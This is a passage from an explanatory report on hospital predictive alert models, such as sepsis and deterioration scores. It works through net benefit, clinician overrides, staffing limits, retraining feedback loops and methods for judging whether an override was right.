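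The hypothetical response rates are close to some real ones. Clinicians using TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis model, confirmed 67% of alerts for patients who met the sepsis criteria and 22% of alerts for other patients. The assumption that 40% of true alerts are new to staff may be too high. At Michigan, the original Epic model flagged roughly 840 hospitalizations with sepsis, but only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. If only one in five of the ward's true alerts were new to staff, the net benefit would be −0.0031.

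The formula also assumes that staff are equally likely to act on alerts whether or not they are news to them. But staff may be more likely to act when they already suspect the condition. Of the ward's 40 true alerts, 16 are news to staff. If staff act on only four of those and on all 24 of the others, they still act on 70% of true alerts, but the net benefit falls to −0.0047. This is a realistic concern because the TREWS clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients with few typical signs of sepsis.

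Another simplification makes the result too pessimistic. The formula counts all 24 needless treatments against the model, although staff would probably have given some of them anyway. If they would have given half of them anyway, the last figure in the table would rise from 0.0025 to 0.0039.

Some published simulations include overrides, but only as a single adherence rate. *Optimizing the Implementation of Clinical Predictive Models to Minimize National Costs* (Rogers, Boussina and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much sepsis alerts could save Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people. In one scenario, the savings were $4 billion a year if physicians followed every recommendation and $3 billion if they followed half. A single rate cannot represent clinicians who reject mostly false alerts, which is the main way overrides can help.

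Halving adherence reduced the savings by only a quarter, probably because the researchers chose new alert thresholds for each adherence rate. On a real ward, sending more alerts to make up for ignored ones would add to the staff's work, which the simulation did not count as a separate cost. Three of the researchers hold equity in a company that develops such models.

### Counting the same work twice

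An analyst who subtracts staff time should check that the threshold probability, p, does not already include it. In their 2016 paper, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg describe an imaginary urologist who chooses a threshold without considering money, but they note that another doctor might want fewer biopsies because they are expensive. That doctor's p would be higher, so the net benefit formula would already include part of that cost in the penalty for each false positive.

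The same problem arises with the earlier decision rule. The ward's 20% threshold already includes the effort of acting, and without that effort it is 10%. An analyst can use 20%, or use 10% and subtract the effort separately, but using 20% and subtracting the effort would count it twice.

The simplest solution is to divide the work at the moment staff decide whether to treat. Reading the chart, examining the patient, making calls and recording an answer come before the decision, so they belong in m. Giving the treatment and monitoring its effects come after it, so they belong in p.

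A quick calculation can also show whether p and V are compatible. On the ward, a true positive is worth five hours of staff time, and the penalty for a false positive is a ninth of that, or about 33 minutes. If a nurse takes 33 minutes to give a needless treatment, the penalty covers only the nurse's time and not the treatment's side effects. The hospital would then need to raise p or reconsider the five hours.

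### When overrides raise net benefit

If every true alert tells staff something they did not already know, overriding a group of alerts raises net benefit when the share of true alerts in the group is below the threshold probability p, because acting on them would have done more harm than good.

Staff on the ward override 12 true alerts and 56 false ones, so 17.6% of the overridden alerts are true. Because this share is higher than a p of 10%, the overrides reduce net benefit at that p from 0.0311 to 0.0253. For a riskier treatment with p at 20%, the same overrides raise net benefit from 0.0200 to 0.0220.

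The same calculation works for TREWS if confirming an alert counts as acting on it. Clinicians dismissed or did not answer 20,947 alerts, of which 2,645 (12.6%) concerned patients who met the sepsis criteria. Those decisions raised net benefit if the treatment's p is above about 13% and reduced it if p is lower. This estimate is rough because some clinicians who left an alert unanswered may already have been treating the patient.

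Overriding a true alert does less harm when staff already know about the patient. If only 40% of true alerts concern patients staff didn't already know about, overriding the ward's 12 true alerts loses the equivalent of 4.8 true positives, while overriding its 56 false alerts saves the equivalent of 6.2, so overrides help even with p at 10%.

But staff may need the 15-minute check to tell true alerts from false ones, and the time it takes can outweigh the benefit of better decisions. On the ward, the overrides gain 1.4 true positives per 1,000 patients, but the checks take staff time equivalent to six, so treating every flagged patient without a check would give a higher net benefit (0.0071 against 0.0025). With p at 20%, the overrides gain 9.2 and the checks are worth the time, although the model's net benefit is still slightly negative. A careful check therefore makes most sense before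 a treatment that can do real harm, and may not be worth the time before a harmless blood test.

### When there is not enough capacity

Staff who agree with an alert may still be unable to act on it. Jung, Kashyap and colleagues simulated how much such limits would reduce the benefit of a model at Stanford Hospital (*A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, 2020). The model estimates a patient's risk of dying within 12 months. A high score prompts the medical team to offer advance care planning, a conversation about what care the patient would want if they became too ill to decide.

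The researchers had model scores for 178 admitted patients. An experienced palliative care nurse read each chart without seeing the score and judged whether the patient's death within a year would be a surprise. The answer was no for 29% of patients, and the researchers counted these as suitable for the conversation. They then simulated 5,000 days averaging 9.4 admissions each, so about 2.7 suitable patients arrived on a typical day.

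The best-case benefit assumed that every suitable patient the model flagged had the conversation. The table shows how much of that benefit remained under various limits, according to the 2020 preprint (journal version published in 2021).

| Limit | Share of best-case benefit |
|---|---|
| Time for one conversation a day | Just under 50% |
| 30% of suitable patients are ruled out for non-clinical reasons, such as having declined before | Just under 75% |
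| Arranging the conversation takes two days on average, and some patients leave first | About 75% |
| Arranging it takes four days on average | 62.5% |
| Three conversations a day, 10% ruled out, two days to arrange | 66% |
| The same limits, but half of the patients missed for lack of time or early discharge have the conversation after leaving | 76% |

The last row suggests adding an outpatient service. At every starting capacity the researchers tried, a service that reached half of the missed patients added more benefit than time for one more hospital conversation a day. Adding hospital capacity cannot help patients who leave before staff can arrange a conversation.

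The true loss from limited capacity may be larger than the simulated loss. The simulation capped only the number of suitable patients who could have a conversation each day, so unsuitable patients never took a place. A real team with time for one conversation might use it on a patient the model had flagged wrongly.

Jung and colleagues measured benefit as savings in health spending, based on a trial from 2002 and 2003. After subtracting the cost of the conversation, talking with a suitable patient saved $8,472, and talking with an unsuitable patient wasted $3,324. These figures imply a threshold probability (p) of about 28%. Because they already include the cost of the conversation, subtracting the team's time for it would count that time twice.

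Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, use the term "realized net benefit" for what a model can achieve within such limits, and give formulas for calculating it before a hospital adopts the model. They distinguish absolute from relative constraints. An absolute constraint cannot be exceeded, as when a hospital has only three intensive care beds. A hospital can exceed a relative constraint by accepting a trade-off, for example by converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk. This recovers some of the lost benefit, but a false positive does more harm because it takes a bed from surgery.

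Suppose staff on the imaginary ward have time to treat only 60 of the 120 flagged patients, and start with those at highest risk. To treat the rest, they would have to borrow nurses from another ward, which raises p for those patients from 10% to 25%.

| Flagged patients, by risk | True | False | Ordinary capacity (p = 10%) | Borrowed capacity (p = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest 60 | 28 | 32 | +0.0244 | not needed |
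| Next 20 | 7 | 13 | +0.0056 | +0.0027 |
| Lowest 40 | 5 | 35 | +0.0011 | −0.0067 |

If the ward had ordinary capacity for all 120 patients, treating them would give a net benefit of 0.0311. If it cannot exceed its limit, the realized net benefit is 0.0244. If it can borrow nurses, it should do so for the next 20 patients, which raises the total to 0.0271. It should not borrow them for the last 40 because, although those patients are just as ill as they would be under ordinary capacity, the harm to patients elsewhere would outweigh the benefit of treating them.

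The timing of a prediction also affects what staff can do with it. In *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support*, Mišić, Rajaram and Gabel (2021) used 19,331 admissions at the University of California, Los Angeles to simulate a clinician who tries to prevent emergency readmissions after surgery. They assumed the clinician could see eight patients per working day and prevent 10% of the readmissions that would otherwise occur among them.

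Three of the models had almost identical standard net benefits, between 0.0049 and 0.0053. But when the clinician worked only on Mondays, two of them saved about $53,000 and $59,000 over the 847 simulated days, after subtracting the clinician's pay, while the third saved about $151,000. The third model could score patients as soon as their surgery was over. The other two needed the length of stay, so they could score patients only on the day they left, and the clinician never saw anyone who left on a day other than Monday.

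### What an hour of staff time is worth

Whether the ward's model is worthwhile depends largely on the value assigned to a true positive, here five staff hours. When each alert takes 15 minutes and 40% of true alerts are news to staff, the net benefit is positive only if a true positive is worth more than about 3.5 staff hours.

If the hospital values time at the hourly wage, almost any useful model will pass this test. At a hypothetical wage of $60 an hour, the $8,472 that Jung and colleagues assign to a successful conversation would pay for 141 hours. If a true positive on the ward were worth that much, the 30 hours spent on alerts would hardly change the net benefit, which would be 0.0083.

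The wage is a reasonable price for an hour of staff time when the hospital can hire someone to do the extra work. It is too low when no more nurses are available, as in the emergency department where managers often could not fill extra shifts even with incentive pay. The value of the hour is then the care the nurse would otherwise have given patients, which economists call the opportunity cost.

The value of staff time changes from shift to shift. On a quiet afternoon, a nurse may have nothing urgent to do, and if nothing is deducted for the time, the ward model's net benefit is 0.0085. On a short-staffed night, when drugs are late and a confused patient keeps trying to get out of bed, an hour may be worth twice the usual amount. The deduction then rises from the equivalent of six true positives per 1,000 patients to 12, and the net benefit falls to −0.0035. The alerts can therefore do net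 harm on some shifts even if the model is equally accurate on all of them.

Each additional hour of staff time also tends to bring less benefit, because staff see the patients at highest risk first. With the best model in the UCLA simulation, a clinician who worked one day a week saved about $5.20 in readmission costs for every dollar of pay. Going from two days a week to five saved only about $1.20 for each extra dollar. An average over all five days would make the last three look much more worthwhile than they are.

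Some staff time does not depend on the number of alerts. At Kaiser Permanente, keeping one rapid response nurse available at all hours takes about 8,700 paid hours a year per hospital, for roughly two alerts a day. That is more than 11 paid hours per alert, even though handling one takes far less time. These nurses also do other useful work, so not all their hours should be attributed to the alerts. But a calculation based only on minutes per alert would omit the paid hours needed to keep a nurse available.

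Even if all those hours counted, they would total only about 320 rapid response nurse hours for each death the researchers estimate the program avoids.

A hospital that does not want to decide how many staff hours a true positive is worth can set a limit on workload instead. *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (2026) compares ways of setting a deterioration model's threshold at a Korean hospital, including one based on the number of alarms per 100 patient-days. A limit on alarms is easier to explain to staff than a true positive's value in hours, although the number of alarms is an imperfect measure of workload.

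### Economic evaluations that leave out alert work

Cost-effectiveness studies of a model often leave out much of the work it creates, as Hu and colleagues' estimate of savings did.

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about a similar omission in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, their evaluation of a commercial model that predicts death in intensive care within six hours. They simulated the costs and health of Korean adults from age 19 until death, with the AI monitoring them whenever they entered intensive care. The AI cost 8.37 million won (about $6,200) for each additional quality-adjusted life year, equivalent to one year in full health. This is well below the researchers' limit for good value, 40 million won.

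Lee and colleagues assume that clinicians reassess the patient after a false alert, but they assign no separate cost to the reassessment or to any tests that follow. They put the cost of the whole system, including training and fitting the software into staff routines, at 1.2 million won (about $890) per monitored admission. AITRICS, which makes the model, supplied this estimate and employs some of the study's authors. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the cost for hospitals where false alerts create a lot of work.

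Death within six hours is rare even in intensive care, so a model can rank patients very well and still be wrong most of the times it raises an alert. *Deep Learning–Based Early Warning Systems in Hospitalized Patients* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports an excellent ranking score of 0.937 for the model in live use. But the model's average positive predictive value across thresholds was only about 0.10, or roughly nine false predictions for each true one.

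The uncounted staff work probably doesn't overturn the study's conclusion by itself. Lee and colleagues calculate that the AI would remain good value until it cost 6.53 million won per admission, so its cost could rise by 5.33 million won, or about $3,950. At a hypothetical staff cost of $40 an hour, that would pay for nearly 100 hours of work on alerts per admission.

The assumed health benefit is a bigger problem. The study assumes that the model flags 55% of the patients who need attention, that clinicians respond appropriately every time, and that their response reduces the flagged patients' risk of death by 15%. The 15% figure comes from earlier research on intensive care specialists and remote monitoring of intensive care units, not from a trial of the AI.

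Overrides and alerts that only repeat what clinicians already know would reduce the benefit and leave less room for the cost of staff time. Suppose clinicians act on 70% of true alerts and 40% give them new information, as on the imaginary ward, so that the AI achieves only 28% of the assumed health gain. Based on the study's published results, the cost per quality-adjusted life year would rise to about 27 million won, still below the limit. But the highest acceptable cost per admission would fall to about 1.83 million won. After paying for the AI, a hospital could afford only about 12 hours of alert work per admission, instead of 100. An admission that lasts several days and produces many false alerts could plausibly require that much alert work.

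The cost per life year can also hide how many patients miss out. Wright, Newman and Payne (2021), in *Quantifying the Impact of Capacity Constraints in Economic Evaluations*, explain that economic evaluations normally consider only one limit, the budget. They examined a genetic test that identifies lung cancer patients who could benefit from a particular drug. The test did not involve AI, but hospitals faced similar obstacles in delivering it. Three of these obstacles together removed 83% of the test's net monetary benefit, which is the health gain expressed in money minus the costs.

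In the simulation, most of that loss occurred because some laboratories did not know how to get paid for the test and so did not offer it. This did not change the cost per life year, because patients who never had the test added neither costs nor benefits. Unanswered alerts are worse value because the hospital pays for the monitoring even when no one has time to respond.

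## Judging whether an override was right, and learning from it

Calculating net benefit requires knowing which alerts were true. While a model runs silently, evaluators can learn this by waiting to see what happens to each patient. Once staff respond to its alerts, their response can change the outcome, so the outcome may not show whether the alert was true.

### Why the patient's outcome does not settle the question

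On the imaginary ward, staff acted on 28 true and 24 false alerts, and overrode 12 true and 56 false ones. Suppose the treatment prevents the condition in three quarters of the patients who would otherwise develop it.

| Patients | Would develop the condition untreated | Actually develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert followed | 28 of 52 (54%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |
| Alert overridden | 12 of 68 (18%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |
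| No alert | 10 of 880 (1%) | 10 of 880 (1%) |

Staff followed the alerts for patients at three times the risk of those whose alerts they overrode, and prevented 21 cases. But the hospital's records contain only the right-hand column, where the patients whose alerts were overridden fell ill more often, so staff seem to have followed the wrong alerts. The model also seems to have got worse, with its positive predictive value falling from 33% to 16% and its sensitivity from 80% to 66%.

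Individual overrides are also hard to judge. A doctor may override an alert because the patient has declined further intensive treatment. If nobody writes that conversation down and the patient dies, it will look from the record as if the doctor ignored a correct warning.

Retraining the model on these records would make matters worse. The new version would estimate a 16% risk for patients like the 120 flagged. If staff treat only patients whose estimated risk is above 20%, they would stop treating such patients, and the next 120 would have 21 more cases. The next retraining would put the estimate back at 33%, and the alerts would resume.

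Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated retraining can make a score swing between two values like this. When staff respond less sharply to the score, it can instead settle at a value that includes its own effect. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 40%, and staff reduce it by a proportion equal to the score. Successive versions of the score would give 40%, 24%, 30% and 28%, and settle near 29%. That figure is right only while staff keep responding to it, and it understates the risk to a patient nobody treats. Liley and colleagues also describe a case in which a score identifies a drug as dangerous, doctors take patients off it, and a new score trained on the results underestimates the drug's danger.

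*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) calls this an outcome feedback loop and warns that its effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, estimated its size by simulating the use of models on 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They held sensitivity at 90% and measured specificity, the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. After one retraining, a model that predicted death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity. A mortality model built after staff had started using a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15%.

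Retraining can improve a model. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, which used six years of past emergency visits, retraining twice a year raised the ranking score from 0.875 to 0.893. Nobody had acted on those forecasts, so the new data still fairly recorded what the model was meant to predict. For models that staff do act on, the researchers in the intensive care simulation recommend tracking how and when predictions influence decisions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Hospitals need to record overrides to do this.

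### Why accuracy after launch can mislead in both directions

A model can also keep its accuracy while harming patients. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe a hypothetical hospital that limits radiotherapy to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors will die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. Because fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, these patients now die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look more accurate than before.

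The meaning of a change in the ranking score therefore depends on what the hospital did before. Suppose a model prompts staff to treat high-risk patients. A fall in the score after launch means the model helped if the hospital previously treated nobody, but did harm if it previously treated everybody. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove this only for a simple case with two groups of patients, and real wards usually treat some patients already. They also show that, in this setting, if the predicted risks match the observed rates both before and after launch, the model has changed nothing and is useless for decisions.

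Agreement between staff and a model can also be misleading, because the model's predictions may reflect what staff have already done. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites a study by Kamran and colleagues in which the Epic Sepsis Model had a ranking score of 0.87 over all its predictions. The score was 0.62 for predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.47, slightly worse than chance, for those made before clinicians had ordered a first culture, lactate test, antibiotic or fluids. When a doctor who has just ordered cultures confirms an alert, the alert and the doctor's judgment may not be independent.

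### Expert review of the chart

Because outcomes are an unreliable guide to whether an override was appropriate, many researchers ask experts to judge it from the patient's record. The available studies mostly concern medication alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction warnings at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Reviewers assessed eight overrides from each of the 62 providers who overrode most often, and judged 338 of the 496 (68.2%) appropriate.

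The reviewers' verdicts seem to be related to harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, describes a study that found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The gap was much smaller for dose warnings (17.6 against 11.1), so an override that looks reasonable can still often precede harm. Reviewers who know that a patient came to harm may also be quicker to call the override wrong, which would exaggerate the relationship. Ideally, they should see only what was in the record when the alert fired.

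Staff can be right to override even a correct alert, so reviewers need to judge the alert and the response separately. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study at two Saudi hospitals, used separate criteria for each.

The main weakness of chart review is that the reviewer sees the same incomplete record as the model. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers of medication alerts had to add a "nondecidable" category because the software had not recorded why physicians overrode the alerts. They found only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode.

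### Comparing patients and comparing staff

Another approach is to compare patients whose alerts staff followed with similar patients whose alerts they overrode. *Exploring timely and safe discharge from ICU* comes close to this by comparing physicians' decisions with a model's predictions over 1,986 patient-days in intensive care. The two agreed on 84.5% of those days. On 120 patient-days, physicians discharged a patient the model classified as unready. These patients were 2.23 times as likely to have an adverse outcome within 72 hours as discharged patients the model classified as ready (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.9).

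The patients discharged despite the model's rating would probably have done worse even if every discharge was right, because the model had rated them as less ready. The result shows that the model can identify patients at higher risk, but not that the physicians should have followed it. To judge the physicians' decisions, the researchers would need to compare these patients with others who had the same score but stayed in intensive care. Even then, the physicians may have kept the second group for reasons that are not in the record.

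*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) offers a way to test whether those missing reasons contain information an algorithm lacks. If physicians have no such information, their decisions should be unrelated to outcomes among patients the algorithm cannot distinguish. If the decisions still predict outcomes, the physicians must be using other information. The researchers applied the test to emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, and their results support having physicians work with an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are. The test can show that physicians' departures from the algorithm are informative as a group, but not which ones were right.

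Differences between clinicians offer a third comparison. If shifts assign patients to doctors more or less by chance, doctors who override often and doctors who rarely do will have similar patients. The harm from the extra overrides is then

extra events per override = difference in event rate / difference in override rate

Suppose one group of doctors overrides 30% of alerts and 5.0% of its flagged patients deteriorate, while another group overrides 60% and 5.6% deteriorate. Dividing the 0.6-point difference in deterioration by the 30-point difference in overrides gives two extra deteriorations for every 100 extra overrides. This assumes that the two groups don't differ in any other way that affects patients. Doctors who override more may also be more experienced, and their skill could hide the harm from their overrides.

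No published study seems to have applied this calculation to a sepsis or deterioration model. The closest is *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which reviewed 300 overrides of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, 200 from frequent overriders and 100 from other providers. The reviewers did not know any provider's override rate, and they agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the study compared only how often the overrides were appropriate and did not compare patient outcomes. Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong if they read the same incomplete chart.

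### Showing alerts at random

The most reliable comparison comes from calculating the score for every patient but hiding a random share of the alerts from staff. Outcomes for patients whose alerts were hidden show what would have happened without the model.

Statistical corrections are a weak substitute for random assignment. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated alerts that advised clinicians not to order laboratory tests with predictable results. When clinicians follow such advice, the hospital never learns what the test would have shown. An analyst could try to correct for the missing results using the share of alerts that clinicians accept, but acceptance probably depends on facts about the patient that aren't in the record. With random assignment, the analyst knows exactly why each result is missing.

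The kidney disease trial described earlier hid a rule-based alert from a comparison group. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized trial of a predictive system, CONCERN, which estimates how worried nurses are from how often they record observations. Hospital units that used CONCERN had a 35.6% lower risk of death and 11.2% shorter stays than units with usual care. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole helped, though the benefit may have come partly from the training and the display. The trial cannot show whether any particular override was right. To test that, a hospital could randomly send some overridden alerts to a second clinician and compare the outcomes with those of the rest.

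A trial that randomly shows or hides alerts needs many patients. Suppose 20% of patients deteriorate when the alert is hidden and 16% when it is shown. A hospital would need about 1,440 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. At two alerts a day, roughly Kaiser Permanente's rate per hospital, enrolling them would take one hospital almost four years.

The hidden alerts would also provide data for retraining that the alerts have not influenced. Liley and colleagues suggest keeping such a "hold-out" group as one remedy for the feedback loop. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating requires recent data from care given without the model, because recording every action that a prediction prompts is often impractical, particularly in the UK. Some patients in the group would go without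 a warning that might have helped them. This is easier to justify before anyone knows whether the alerts work than after a trial has shown that they save lives.

### When clinicians and a model disagree

Overrides are most worth studying if clinicians and models notice different things. In *Developing and Validating a Prediction Model For Death or Critical Illness*, Verma, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do at a Toronto hospital. On weekdays, a research assistant asked attending physicians, residents and nurses which of their current patients were likely to die or need intensive care during their stay. The researchers collected 3,374 predictions about 960 hospitalizations and compared them with those of a model the clinicians never saw.

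The table gives the typical result when the researchers repeatedly drew one clinician's prediction per hospitalization. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Who considered the patient high risk | Patients | Died or went to intensive care | Approximate events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 11 | 60.0% | 7 |
| Only the model | 23 | 34.8% | 8 |
| Only the clinician | 54 | 26.5% | 14 |
| Neither | 872 | 3.7% | 32 |

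Clinicians and the model agreed about 92% of patients, mostly because both rated them as not high risk. Of the 88 patients whom at least one rated high risk, both rated only 11 high risk. The patients they disagreed about accounted for 36% of all deaths and intensive care admissions. Counting a patient as high risk if either rated them so detected 49% of these events, 16 percentage points more than clinicians alone and 24 more than the model alone. About one in three of the patients flagged this way had an event, much the same as for clinicians alone.

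These results suggest that clinicians should be slow to override an alert simply because it surprises them. Of the 23 patients whom the model flagged but the clinician did not, eight (35%) died or went to intensive care. By the rule in the previous section, ignoring these alerts would do more harm than good whenever the treatment's threshold probability is below 35%. But the sample is small, and the true share could plausibly be from about 20% to 55%. It is also unclear how many of these deaths and admissions staff could have prevented.

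The comparison was slightly uneven. Verma and colleagues used the model's highest score from the previous 48 hours, so it had several chances to flag a patient, while the clinician gave one answer. Intensive care admission is also partly the clinicians' own decision. Four of the researchers co-invented a similar system that a start-up acquired.

Newer studies disagree about how much clinicians add. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025), triage nurses at six New York emergency departments predicted whether each patient would be admitted. Across 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model did not improve its accuracy (86.2%, against 86.7% for the model alone at the same threshold). By the published figures, predicting that no one would be admitted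 would have been right about 80% of the time, so these accuracies are less impressive than they look. The model correctly identified 70.8% of the patients who were admitted, compared with 64.8% for the nurses.

*Data vs. Intuition*, a conference abstract by Edelson, Carey and colleagues, covered 14,265 ward patients. Adding nurses' judgement to eCART, a machine learning model for deterioration, slightly lowered its ranking score, from 0.78 to 0.75. In records from 208 US hospitals, Wan and colleagues found that predictions improved when a model combined a standard warning score with how often nurses recorded observations. The model using only the warning score was right in 12% of the cases it flagged, compared with 19% for the model using only observation frequency and 26% for the model using both. The combined model also caught slightly more of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest.

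How researchers recorded the nurses' judgement may explain much of the difference. The New York nurses answered yes or no, and the nurses in the eCART study chose between "stable/expected" and "managing instability", so their answers don't show how worried they were. Nover and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses outperformed a scoring tool when they were confident. How often a nurse checks a patient is a finer measure of concern. Wan and colleagues also had an easier task, because the simple warning score leaves more room for improvement than eCART does.

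In early results from Burger, Pasquier and colleagues' *A study on intensive care early event prediction*, models predicted imminent circulatory and respiratory failure notably better than clinicians did. The researchers still expect the models to complement clinicians' judgement.

### A proposal to learn from overrides

If overrides contain information that a model lacks, the model could learn from them. In April 2026, Singh and colleagues at the company Altitude proposed a way to do this for software that recommends treatments for chronic illness. They divide overrides into five types, each of which should change a different part of the system.

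| Type | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Knows something about the patient that the system does not | The patient information the system uses |
| Judgement | Has the same information but disagrees | The system's estimate of which advice is best |
| Workflow | Agrees but lacks the time, staff or tools | Nothing, and the override is left out of training |
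| Protocol | Has to follow a local rule | The system's information about local rules |
| Capability | Lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of the clinician's skill, and the support offered |

The capability type is the most original. Suppose the software recommends starting a heart failure drug, and a nurse practitioner who has never prescribed it refers the patient to a cardiologist. The advice may have been right. If most clinicians on the platform are equally inexperienced, a system that treats every override as evidence that the advice was wrong will learn to stop giving that advice. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias, and it is most likely to remove advice that is correct but hard to carry out.

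Their remedy is to give more weight to skilled clinicians:

weight = b + c × skill

where skill runs from 0 to 1, and b and c are constants that the developers choose. Whether this works depends on the constants. Suppose 70% of clinicians have a skill of 0.2 and reject the advice, while 30% have a skill of 0.9 and accept it. The full method is more complicated than a vote, but a weighted vote illustrates the problem.

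| Constants | Weight of rejections | Weight of acceptances | Advice survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.1, c = 1 | 70 × 0.3 = 21 | 30 × 1.0 = 30 | Yes |
| b = 0.5, c = 1 | 70 × 0.7 = 49 | 30 × 1.4 = 42 | No |

Weighting by skill also creates risks, several of which Singh and colleagues acknowledge. If the skilled clinicians share a mistaken habit, the system will learn it faster. Once the system stops giving a piece of advice, nobody can accept or override it, so no new data would reveal the mistake. Override rates would then be low, and the system would appear to be working well.

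The framework came from work on a single platform, and the company has not reported any validation. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way, and the override rates in their examples are illustrative.

### Can software tell why someone overrode it?

Clinicians do not label their overrides by type, so Singh and colleagues' proposal depends on inferring the type from what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, comparisons with other clinicians, and any recorded reasons.

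The alternative a clinician chooses narrows the type of override only to two possibilities. A small change, such as another drug of the same class, suggests context or judgement. A completely different course, such as a referral, suggests protocol or capability. A nurse practitioner who refers every heart failure patient, for example, might lack confidence or might work in a clinic that requires a cardiologist's approval. The clinician's history doesn't separate these explanations either, since both would produce the same referral every time. But a lack of confidence calls for training, while an approval requirement calls for a change to the system's information about local rules.

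Comparing clinicians with their colleagues can help if skilled and unskilled clinicians work under the same rules. If the skilled ones in the same clinic start the drug themselves, a local rule is unlikely to explain why a colleague did not. But the system estimates skill partly from how well its own model predicts a clinician's choices, so a clinician who often disagrees with the model for good reasons could look unskilled and lose influence over it. Singh and colleagues recognize this circularity and propose checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. That brings back the problem on the imaginary ward, where outcomes made good decisions look bad. They accept that the check would need careful methods for establishing cause and effect, which they do not develop.

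Context and judgement are even harder to separate, because the difference is whether the clinician had information that the system lacked. If that information was never recorded, no one can infer it with confidence from patterns in the record.

Clinicians' skill would be harder to infer from their responses to hospital alerts than from their responses to chronic care recommendations. Singh and colleagues estimate that a clinician with 200 chronically ill patients would respond to 400 to 600 recommendations a week. Clinicians using TREWS averaged about 14 flagged patients each over nearly two years, far too few to estimate anyone's skill. Many alerts also get no reply, which leaves the software very little data to use.

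### What recorded reasons cost, and how far to trust them

The simplest way to find out why someone overrode an alert is to ask. Singh and colleagues argue that even ten seconds of input per recommendation would be intolerable in a busy chronic care service, but give no data. A clinician who spent ten seconds on each of 500 recommendations a week would spend about 83 minutes in total. On the imaginary ward, giving a reason for each of the 68 overrides would take about 11 minutes in total, compared with the 30 hours staff spend on the alerts. The time needed is therefore a serious objection to asking for reasons when software gives constant advice, but a weak one when a model raises a few alerts a day. The interruption may still annoy people, since ten seconds is about four times as long as the typical inpatient pop-up stayed open at Duke.

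The reliability of recorded reasons is a bigger problem. Singh and colleagues describe them as a direct but noisy label, and there seems to be little research on how noisy they are. The clinician in Pennsylvania who pressed "no suspected sepsis" just to clear the screen recorded a medical judgement that nobody had made. Clinicians may also have to give a false answer when the menu does not list their real reason.

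Some reasons are also embarrassing to give. Singh and colleagues suggest "not comfortable initiating" as one option, but they also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors where each clinician's skills fall short. A clinician who knows about the dashboard has a motive to choose "patient preference" instead. If 20 of 100 overrides resulted from a lack of skill but clinicians admitted it in only five, the system would count the other 15 as evidence about patients or about the advice. It could then suppress the correct advice that the framework was designed to protect.

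A hospital could measure this error by having someone with no role in staff appraisals interview clinicians about a random sample of overrides soon after they happen. If the reasons clinicians gave in interviews differed from those they chose from the menu in a third of cases, the hospital would know not to retrain a model on the menu choices alone. Three-minute interviews about seven of the ward's 68 overrides would take 21 minutes of the interviewer's time and 21 minutes of clinicians' time in total, and could also reveal facts about patients that were never recorded.

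## Changes in design, staffing and rules, and what they achieve

The reasons staff give for overriding a model can help a hospital choose a remedy. If most alerts are false, raising the alert threshold may help, but it won't help a nurse who agrees with an alert but has no time to act on it. Researchers have tested changes to the software much more often than changes to staffing.

### Fewer alerts

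The warning score whose alerts Duke's nurses mostly ignored clearly produced too many of them. Amusa and colleagues report that some patients set off more than 100 alerts in 24 hours. The alerts did not significantly change the risk of death or transfer to intensive care at either hospital.

With a higher threshold, the software sends alerts only for patients with a higher predicted risk. No trial seems to have randomly assigned wards to different thresholds for the same model, so the evidence for raising the threshold comes mainly from calculation. On the imaginary ward of 1,000 patients, the hospital could limit alerts to the 60 patients at highest risk.

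| | Alerts for 120 patients | Alerts for the highest 60 |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 40 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 56% |
| Positive predictive value | 33% | 47% |
| Net benefit if staff act on every alert | 0.0311 | 0.0244 |
| Net benefit after overrides, staff time and cases staff already knew about | 0.0025 | 0.0038 |

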